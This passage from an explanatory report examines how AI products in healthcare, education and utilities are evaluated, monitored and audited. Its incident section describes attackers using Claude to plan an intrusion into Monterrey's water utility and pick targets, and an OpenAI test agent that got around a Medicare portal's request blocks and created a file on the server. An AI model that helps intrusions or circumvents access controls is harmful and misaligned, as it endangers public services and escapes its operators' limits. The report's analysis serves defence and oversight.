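Four days after the first study ended, another team began a trial of AI Consult at Penda's 16 clinics, this time with health outcomes as the main measure. The team enrolled 9,691 patients and randomised 103 clinical officers (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

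Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were instead lower in the AI group, at 0.77 times those in the control group. The 95% confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, includes the possibility of no effect. The researchers estimated that the tool could prevent as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one extra.

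Clinicians' notes did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. The university based its headline on this finding. A hospital manager who read only the headline could miss that the trial's main result showed no clear benefit to patients.

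Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Like the British participants, the clinicians did not use much of the model's good advice.

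The second trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain why it found no clear effect on patients. Most patients in primary care also get better whatever the clinician does, so there were few failures to prevent. Some clinicians in the control group may also have learned from the tool during the earlier study. Despite their different headlines, both studies found better decisions on paper but no clear difference in how patients fared.

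### Pupils with two versions of GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two products built on the same model. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey practised maths in three groups. One group used GPT Base, a plain chat window much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third group worked without AI.

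During practice, pupils with GPT Base, the plain version, solved 48% more problems than pupils without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. On a later test without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% worse than pupils who had practised without AI, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as those pupils.

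Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". They copied its answers, some of them wrong, and had not learned the method when they had to work alone. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that pupils also misjudged how much they had learned, so a satisfaction survey might not have revealed the problem. With a more accurate model, pupils would copy fewer wrong answers, but they would still be copying instead of learning the method.

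Both products used GPT-4, so evaluating GPT-4 alone could not have predicted the difference between them, which came from the integrator's decisions. The tutor's safeguards largely removed the harm but brought no measurable gain on the test, despite a large gain during practice sessions. A school that judged the tutor by homework scores would have greatly overestimated its benefit.

### A supervised tutor in UK classrooms

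In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi tested a more closely supervised product. The trial ran for seven weeks in five UK secondary schools, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. LearnLM was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google had trained further for teaching. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform gave either a ready-made hint or an online chat with a tutor. A human tutor wrote the messages in some chats. In others, LearnLM drafted them and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

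| Support after a wrong answer | Right on the second try | Right on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better measure of learning, because the pupil works on a new problem without help. On that measure, LearnLM leads human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial gives good evidence that supervised LearnLM works better than a hint, but only weak evidence that it works better than a human tutor.

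Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. They most often edited the others to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. The tutors later reviewed the drafts they had changed and found five factual errors and nothing harmful. That count excludes any mistakes the tutors approved without noticing.

Since a qualified teacher checked every message, the trial does not show what would happen if LearnLM wrote to pupils directly, as a homework tutor would. Only 74 pupils were in the group that could chat with a tutor. Their chats were about maths and took place during lessons, so the trial did not test how LearnLM would respond to a pupil writing late in the evening about trouble at home.

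### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

The models in these trials are now old. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that four recent systems scored between 92% and 99% on MedQA, so the exam can hardly measure further progress. It is still unclear whether people using newer models also do better.

Newer models have had mixed results in tests without users. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of patients' questions about breathing problems, GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers of three models. But all three sometimes rated a case as less urgent than it was and made major safety errors, especially in acute cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which also had no human participants, argues that consumer health chatbots'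 scores depend partly on how the tester puts the question.

Newer trials include people. The *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* gave complex kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, and let 53 of the participants use a model built for longer reasoning. It calls the earlier evidence on clinicians "limited and mixed". The cases were written, so the trial measures diagnosis, not patient outcomes. More integrators could copy the design of *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026). People preparing for a doctor's appointment used one of three chat assistants in the Google Health App. The assistants looked identical and differed only in their written instructions, so the trial can isolate the effect of those instructions.

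A newer model might close part of the gap if it questioned users the way a doctor does, which would help people who leave out a symptom. It would help less with people who read the right suggestion and then disregard it, who accounted for the larger loss in the British study.

### Rare harms, slow effects and updates

No serious adverse event in the second Kenyan trial appeared to come from AI Consult, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. By the rule of three, with no such events among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 0.064%, or about 1 in 1,560. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the trial could not rule out about 250 such harms annually. The real limit is probably higher, because patients of the same clinician are not fully independent cases. Agweyu and colleagues say detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken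 more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

Rare benefits are just as hard to detect. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had prompted her to refer an infant whose heart defect she would otherwise have missed. She may well be right, but a few such cases among thousands of patients with coughs and fevers would barely change the average outcome.

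The trials were also short. The second Kenyan trial followed patients for 14 days, and the LearnLM trial followed pupils only as far as the next topic, so neither could show whether people lose skills after years of use. Bastani and colleagues could measure a loss because they took the AI away before the test, which neither Kenyan study did. In the first Kenyan study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and did not fall among the others. Korom and colleagues believe the clinicians were learning from the alerts. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that avoided alerts. To find out, researchers would have to withdraw the tool from some clinicians after a year or more and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who never had it.

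Updates are the hardest problem, because a trial tests one version of a product and takes a long time. The British study finished collecting data in October 2024 and appeared in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Google has since moved LearnLM's teaching abilities into its main Gemini models, and the LearnLM team advises anyone repeating the trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than the model it tested. Penda designed AI Consult to make it easy to replace GPT-4o with another model.

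A clinic can't enrol 10,000 patients for every update. It could run the new version on live visits without displaying the alerts, have experts rate a sample, and leave slower effects to monitoring after adoption. The ratings would show whether the alerts were still correct, but not whether clinicians would still act on them. In Penda's early tests, clinicians started ignoring red alerts when there were too many, so a new model that flagged more real problems could still make care worse.

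## Monitoring and audits of AI systems in use in hospitals

Studies of products in daily use can pick up rare harms and the effects of updates, which trials tend to miss. Researchers compare a product's predictions for real patients with what happened to those patients and count how often the product was right. These studies can cover hundreds of thousands of patients over several years. But without random assignment, researchers can't easily tell whether patients did better or worse because of the product or because of something else that changed at the same time.

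Hospitals supply most of the published evidence, probably because they already keep the data. An electronic record holds the model's score, the clinician's orders and the patient's outcome, and university hospitals employ people who publish studies. Few comparable studies exist for water utilities or schools. A water utility could compare its sensor logs with an AI adviser's recommendations. Schools would have more difficulty, because a pupil's exam results arrive months later and depend on much besides the AI tutor.

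### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use medical record software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a fairly simple statistical formula, not a language model, but few AI products in hospitals have had as much outside scrutiny.

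Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63.

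Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies, and did not count alerts as correct if they came after a clinician had acted.

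Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A hospital that wants earlier warnings needs to know how well the model performs before the doctor has noticed anything, which Epic's figure did not measure.

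### From accuracy to the share of correct alerts

Ward staff mostly want to know how many alerts are real. The answer depends on the model's sensitivity (the share of patients with sepsis that it flags), its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis that it leaves alone) and the prevalence of sepsis (how common it is):

share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

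*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the first version had a sensitivity of 33% at the usual alert setting. The other published figures imply a specificity of about 82%. In 1,000 hospital stays, 70 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 23 of them and misses 47. It also flags about 167 (18%) of the other 930 patients, so only 23 of 190 alerts, or 12%, are correct. Staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

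Raising the threshold would produce fewer false alerts but miss more cases. Even a much better model gives many false alerts when a condition is rare, because so many patients don't have it.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses a different technique, which combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. It also uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains.

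In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version of the sepsis model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. To compare the sites, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
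|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth's rate of false alarms was a third of Oregon's, but its alerts were correct less often because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

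The new version did better than the old one at every site, and this time Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86) were close to what outsiders found. But the results exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, it gave a usable warning for only about 42% of the hospital's sepsis patients.

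The table also counts each patient once, at the first alert, although the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* similarly reports that 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, but only about 4% of individual alerts were correct. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor whether its accuracy figure is per patient or per alert.

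By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one, four years after the Michigan study. The 2026 study did not test whether the new version saves lives.

### How hospitals detect drift

A model that passes a local check can still get worse. To detect this drift, a hospital chooses an outcome and regularly compares the model's predictions with what happened to each patient, once that is known. Some hospitals plot the results on control charts, which show when a figure leaves its normal range. Factories developed many of these methods for data far more uniform than a hospital's.

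*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that the US Veterans Health Administration runs on more than five million people to predict who will go into hospital or die within 90 days. The researchers checked each December's scores against outcomes the following March. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, 18.3% went into hospital or died within 90 days of the December 2016 scores, compared with 14.3% for the December 2020 scores. They estimated that the model wrongly flagged 18,288 more people as a result. They found no significant drift before the pandemic.

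In both years, the model caught about 48% of the veterans who had these outcomes, but the share of veterans who had them fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Putting the lower figure into the formula above, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, reduces the share of flags that are correct to about 15%. Rarer outcomes therefore explain most of the fall in correct flags, and a hospital that tracked only that share might retrain a model that didn't need it.

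Waiting for outcomes also delays any warning of a problem with the model. A hospital can't fully check a 90-day prediction for three months, and by then the model has scored many more patients. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as well. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, the hospital could check how well the scores predict survival to day 5. This gives an earlier warning, but it could miss a problem that affects only later deaths.

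Small hospitals face another delay because they have fewer patients to count. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 18.3% to 14.3%, a hospital would need to check about 1,300 flagged patients before the change and 1,300 after it. At 20 flagged patients a week, checking each group would take more than a year.

### When clinicians act on the alerts

When doctors act on a model's alert and prevent the harm it predicted, the alert looks like a false alarm in the hospital's data. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of those 100 would deteriorate without extra care. Another 20 deteriorate among the 900 it did not flag. The model's alerts are correct 30% of the time, and it catches 30 of 50 cases, or 60%. If doctors act on the alerts and prevent 15 of the 30 cases, only 15% of the alerts will appear correct, and the model will appear to have caught 15 of 35 cases, or 43%.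 Based on these figures, the hospital might switch off a model that was working well.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), a preprint based on simulations, discusses several ways to monitor predictive tools. A hospital could hide the alerts for some patients chosen at random, which would give an accurate result but might deny those patients good care. It could also track deaths or other outcomes directly, but these change with the seasons and with other treatments.

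One proposed correction is to estimate how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and add these back. In the example, adding the 15 prevented cases to the 15 that occurred gives the correct figure of 30 in 100. To estimate the 15, the hospital has to know how well the treatment works and who would have received it without the alert. No test can confirm that the estimate has accounted for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it would not yet work for a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

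Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The 2026 study counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient without an infection, that patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed, and who never got those orders, would not count as a case. Wong and colleagues think the first effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old one.

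### Errors in AI-written notes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to correct and approve. Nothing that happens later shows whether a note was accurate, so someone has to read it to check.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis in 2024. Thirty-one doctors produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and rated 356 of the drafts. They found something missing in 18% of these, invented content in 11.5%, and real information that was wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. If the sample was typical, about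 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error that serious.

The sample may not have been typical. The doctors were volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes they were asked to rate. They also worked from memory, usually a few hours after the visit, and did not compare the draft with a recording. A doctor who has forgotten a remark won't notice that it is missing, so the true rate of omissions could be higher.

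The audit rated drafts and did not count how many serious errors reached the final record. Doctors left 15% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged. Some of those drafts were probably fine, but others may have gone through unread. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking editing rates over time because the vendor can supply them automatically. A fall in edits would be hard to interpret, though, because it could mean that the drafts had improved or that doctors had stopped checking them.

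An audit in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, conducted before the second Kenyan trial, tracked whether errors reached the patient record. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, report that reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%). In 67 cases, the advice appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, however, the reviewers judged that an existing risk had been fully removed. The audit suggests that clinicians let more than half of the harmful advice through, but it can't show how many patients were harmed as a result.

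Error rates for AI scribes are hard to compare because studies count different things. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a test by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.47% of 12,999 sentences contained invented content. If a note has 20 sentences and errors fall at random, that rate would put invented content in about a quarter of notes, which is worse than a rate of 11.5% of notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen invented content, but that figure depends heavily on how long each person had used the scribe.

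### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Regulators' records give a wider view of AI products that count as medical devices. Two studies matched lists of AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised with its recall records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found recalls for 60 of 950 devices (6.3%). Those devices had 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 recalled devices out of 903 (4.8%), using data that ended about three months earlier.

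Both studies tested whether devices with weak evidence were more likely to be recalled. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had been recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one, but the link was weak and uncertain once they took other features of the devices into account. Companies that skip clinical studies may also be less careful in other ways, so neither result proves that a study would have prevented the recalls.

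Many of the recalls may have had little to do with AI. Products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. The most commonly reported problems with recalled devices were in how people used them. Most of the 903 devices were for radiology, so these figures are weak evidence about products built on language models.

Reports of individual incidents are even less complete. US rules require manufacturers and hospitals to report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports on AI devices between 2010 and 2023. A blood glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes accounted for 594 of them. Their makers may report more diligently or sell to more people, so the counts don't show that these two products are the most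 dangerous.

All 943 reports omitted where the event happened, and 32% omitted the date. Only two recorded a death, and both described it as unrelated to the device. The forms also have no good category for a model that works poorly on one group of patients or gets worse over time. Clinicians may not recognise either problem from one wrong result, since both show up only across many patients.

The reports also don't record how often people used each device, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the 943 reports. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want future reports to include the software version, what the clinician did with the output and, where possible, the number of uses. The version matters because developers keep changing these products. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis which found that 44.9% of the radiology AI devices it examined had received software updates.

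## Incident reports of failures and attacks that reached public services

Some incidents leave a much fuller record than an adverse-event form. When investigators recover the attackers' files or a parliament publishes the emails, outsiders can work out which safeguard failed. But a handful of such cases can't show how often harm occurs, and neither can adverse-event forms. Many of the people who write the reports also have something to sell or defend.

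AI can harm a public service in two ways. The service may adopt an AI product that fails, as the Los Angeles school district did in 2024. Or outsiders may use a released model to attack the service, as happened to Monterrey's water utility. An attack of this kind doesn't depend on the service using any AI.

### The Los Angeles "Ed" chatbot

In March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District launched Ed, a chatbot that answered questions from pupils and parents about grades, attendance and schoolwork. The start-up AllHere had built it under a contract worth up to $6 million. About three months after the launch, AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave, its chief executive left, and the district switched the chatbot off. The district had already paid about $3 million.

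Chris Whiteley, a former senior engineer at AllHere, told the education news site The 74 that Ed broke the district's rules on pupils' data. He said the software put personal details into prompts that didn't need them, shared the prompts with other companies and processed many of them abroad. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors, alleging that she had greatly overstated the company's revenue.

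No release evaluation of the underlying model could have found either problem. But AllHere's engineers could see the prompts, and the district could have asked for a sample of them before launch. It could also have asked for audited accounts before signing the contract.

Whiteley's claims are one former employee's account, and they don't establish that anyone misused the data. Ed ran too briefly to provide much evidence on whether it helped pupils learn.

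### The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. One victim was the utility that runs water and drainage for greater Monterrey. Gambit Security recovered much of the attacker's material and asked Dragos, which sells security products and services for industrial plants, to help analyse the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, published in May 2026, draws on more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts written by AI.

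The attacker used two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and revised them based on the results. The GPT models processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. Once inside the utility's office network, the attacker had Claude survey it. Claude identified a server that connected the office network to the plant's operational technology and rated it an important target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems. Claude then tried a long list of passwords on the server's login page. None of them worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

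Anthropic and OpenAI had a chance to catch this, because both companies host their models and can look for misuse. But each saw only part of the operation. OpenAI probably had the harder job, because turning stolen records into Spanish summaries may look much like ordinary office work. The utility could have noticed the intruder in its office network before the attempt on the plant. Its login page kept the intruder out, but it is unclear whether this was because the password was strong or the guesses were poor.

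Dragos believes AI cut the time needed to develop the tools from days or weeks to hours. Its analysts are experienced, but they had no similar attacker without AI for comparison. Dragos also concludes that firewalls and software updates are no longer enough and that utilities need to monitor their plant networks, but it has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells such monitoring. Its other main conclusion is that the techniques were already public and the models gave the attacker no new ability against industrial equipment. This is easier to trust because it could reduce Dragos's sales.

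Other vendors were less careful. The head of another security company says in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* that AI tools are lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero", but an attacker in Monterrey who used two of these tools couldn't get past a login page.

### AI-assisted attacks on industrial controllers

In August 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which warned of a wider campaign. PLCs (programmable logic controllers) are small industrial computers that operate equipment such as pumps and valves. The attackers look for controllers that anyone can reach over the internet, especially those with old software or weak passwords. They use AI to write attack scripts, which they disguise as monitoring software. Energy and water are among the six sectors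 they target most. The agencies judge that the attackers are probably exploring and practising now so that they can disrupt services later.

The advisory names no attacker or victim. It also doesn't explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts, so outsiders can't verify that claim.

Other attacks did disrupt water supplies that summer. According to a lawyers' summary on Mondaq (2026), utilities in at least seven states reported incidents to the FBI after 27 July. Attackers reached exposed controllers, changed the passwords and locked the operators out. The attacks caused flooding and loss of water pressure, and some utilities told residents to boil their water. In Minnesota, an attack on more than 30 municipal systems forced one treatment plant offline for a few hours.

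The summary contains no reference to AI use in these attacks. Investigators may not have looked for it or may not have disclosed it. So far, there is no documented use of AI in the attacks known to have disrupted water supplies. The evidence of AI use is strongest for the Monterrey intrusion, which did not reach the plant.

The same weaknesses appear in the advisory and in the summer attacks, so the utility was usually best placed to prevent harm. But the agencies warn that a contractor may have remote access to a utility's controller without the utility realising the risk. A utility can therefore have the same trouble with an ordinary supplier that the Los Angeles district had with AllHere.

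### Attack plans in a simulation

The security company Frenos tested ten AI models on industrial targets in simulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Most of the 16,980 tests in the October 2026 study (13,884) were single decisions. Another 2,520 were requests for a complete attack plan, and 576 were simulated runs.

The headline figure applies only to the three best commercial models, which produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model did so in 36.2% of attempts and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%. Yeni Şafak links this gap to differences in security safeguards. A difference in ability seems more likely, since stronger safeguards would have lowered the commercial models' scores.

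Frenos noted that it gave the models information about the targets, that the study involved no real plant, and that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker didn't have. It also said the study did not show that AI could find targets or carry out attacks without human direction. The Monterrey case went further than the simulation in one respect, because Claude picked out the target, although a person had ordered the survey. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison.

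A test that requires models to carry out an attack is more demanding than one that asks them to plan it. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. One of the networks required a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose steadily each time the testers multiplied the computing power a model could use during the attack, with no sign of levelling off, so an attacker with more money could get further with the same model.

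### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site gives researchers aggregate statistics. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the restrictions, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

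This case fits neither route exactly. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, had not adopted the agent, but no hostile outsider was involved and OpenAI had not released the model.

The agent read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information. The government called the impact minor.

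The notification was slow, as emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November show. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct the dates:

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia (10 September) | at least 29 days |
| From the email to a Services Australia team noticing it | about 36 hours |
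| From then until the agency took the site offline (15 September) | about 4 days |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Using the flaw required no account or password, so anyone else could have done it while the site stayed online.

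OpenAI was best placed to catch the agent because it was running the test and could have blocked or monitored the agent's internet access. It found the break-in only after the Hugging Face attack, when it reviewed billions of past runs. The run might even have passed a test that checks only the end result, the kind Kapoor criticised.

Services Australia could have fixed or retired the site, an old system, and might have spotted the activity in its own logs. The national auditor, ANAO, had earlier found the agency's arrangements for recovering from cyber incidents only partly effective.

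The accounts of what else the agent did are hard to reconcile. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. According to the later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also spoke of dozens of other cases. The full extent is still unclear, and the government has not published the findings of its own review.

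OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Albanese has promised mandatory reporting. The review recommends only that the government "consider" it, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes.

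### Why checks on AI products do not stop outside attacks

The Monterrey attacker brought the AI models, so a utility that banned AI altogether would have been just as exposed. A utility could not have kept the attacker out of its office network by testing an AI chlorine adviser on its own sensor data, comparing the adviser's recommendations with what operators do and watching for drift. Such checks would not have helped at the Medicare site either, because Services Australia had no AI product to check.

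The two routes can overlap when a utility gives an AI product access to its controllers, because an attacker may then try to take over the product, for example by prompt injection. Product checks help against this, but they cover only the product and the systems it can access.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to make one executive responsible for two separate jobs, managing the risks from attackers' use of AI and those from the organisation's own use. A utility relies mostly on ordinary plant security to protect itself from outside attackers. An AI developer can refuse harmful requests and close the accounts of people who misuse its models, but the utility has no contract with the attacker's AI supplier and can't inspect its misuse filters.

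### Giving defenders access first

Developers and governments have tried to help defenders through staged access, in which a developer gives a model with advanced hacking skills to selected organisations before the public, or permanently limits the full version to them. Software makers can then use the model to find and repair flaws in their products, and operators can use it to look for weak points in their networks. The US executive order of June 2026 provides for early release to "trusted partners", and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small vetted group.

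AI can help defenders find serious flaws. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that in October 2026 governments and companies were rushing to fix critical flaws in a programming language that runs many of the world's websites. Someone had found the vulnerability with a powerful OpenAI model. But the repair still has to reach every affected machine. Under the US advisory, plant operators should test updates before installing them on working equipment, so a head start of a few weeks might run out before a waterworks has finished installing them.

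Early access would also have done little about the weaknesses in the water cases, because discovering that a controller still has its factory password doesn't require an advanced model. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that Australia's Department of Home Affairs has told government agencies that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix neglected basics. That is sound advice for a town's waterworks too. One security executive told SC Media that a small utility may have a single IT person for everything from email to the treatment plant. Such a utility would struggle to use an advanced model even if it got one. Early access is probably worth much more to the companies that write the utilities' software, because one repair can protect thousands of customers.

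The head start lasts only while attackers lack comparable models. If Frenos's figures are right, open-weight models were still well behind the best commercial ones in October 2026. Once an open-weight model catches up, its developer can't withdraw it from people who have already downloaded it. Attackers can also keep using older commercial models, as in Monterrey, and the British results suggest that they can get better results from those models by paying for more computing power.

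Staged access would not have protected the Medicare site either. It controls who receives a model from the developer, and OpenAI had not yet released that agent.

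## How checks can be linked from developer to integrator to deployer

Ordinary plant security protects a waterworks from attackers who use their own AI. If the utility also buys an AI product, someone has to check it, but no single party knows the model, the software and the plant.

Safety engineers often deal with this by having each party write down what it guarantees and what it assumes about use. The next party then shows that the assumptions hold or does new tests. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) cites a framework of this kind by Burton and colleagues for automated driving, in which each guarantee applies only under defined assumptions. For the chlorine adviser, the statements might look like this (the details are invented):

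| Party | Guarantees | Assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The named version of the model will not change before a stated date | Something other than the model checks its output before any machinery acts on it |
| Integrator | The product rejects any dose outside the range the utility sets, and logs every recommendation | The chlorine sensors are accurate to within 5%, and a trained operator reads each recommendation |
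| Utility | Staff calibrate the sensors weekly, and every shift has a trained operator | The river water stays as it was during the trial |

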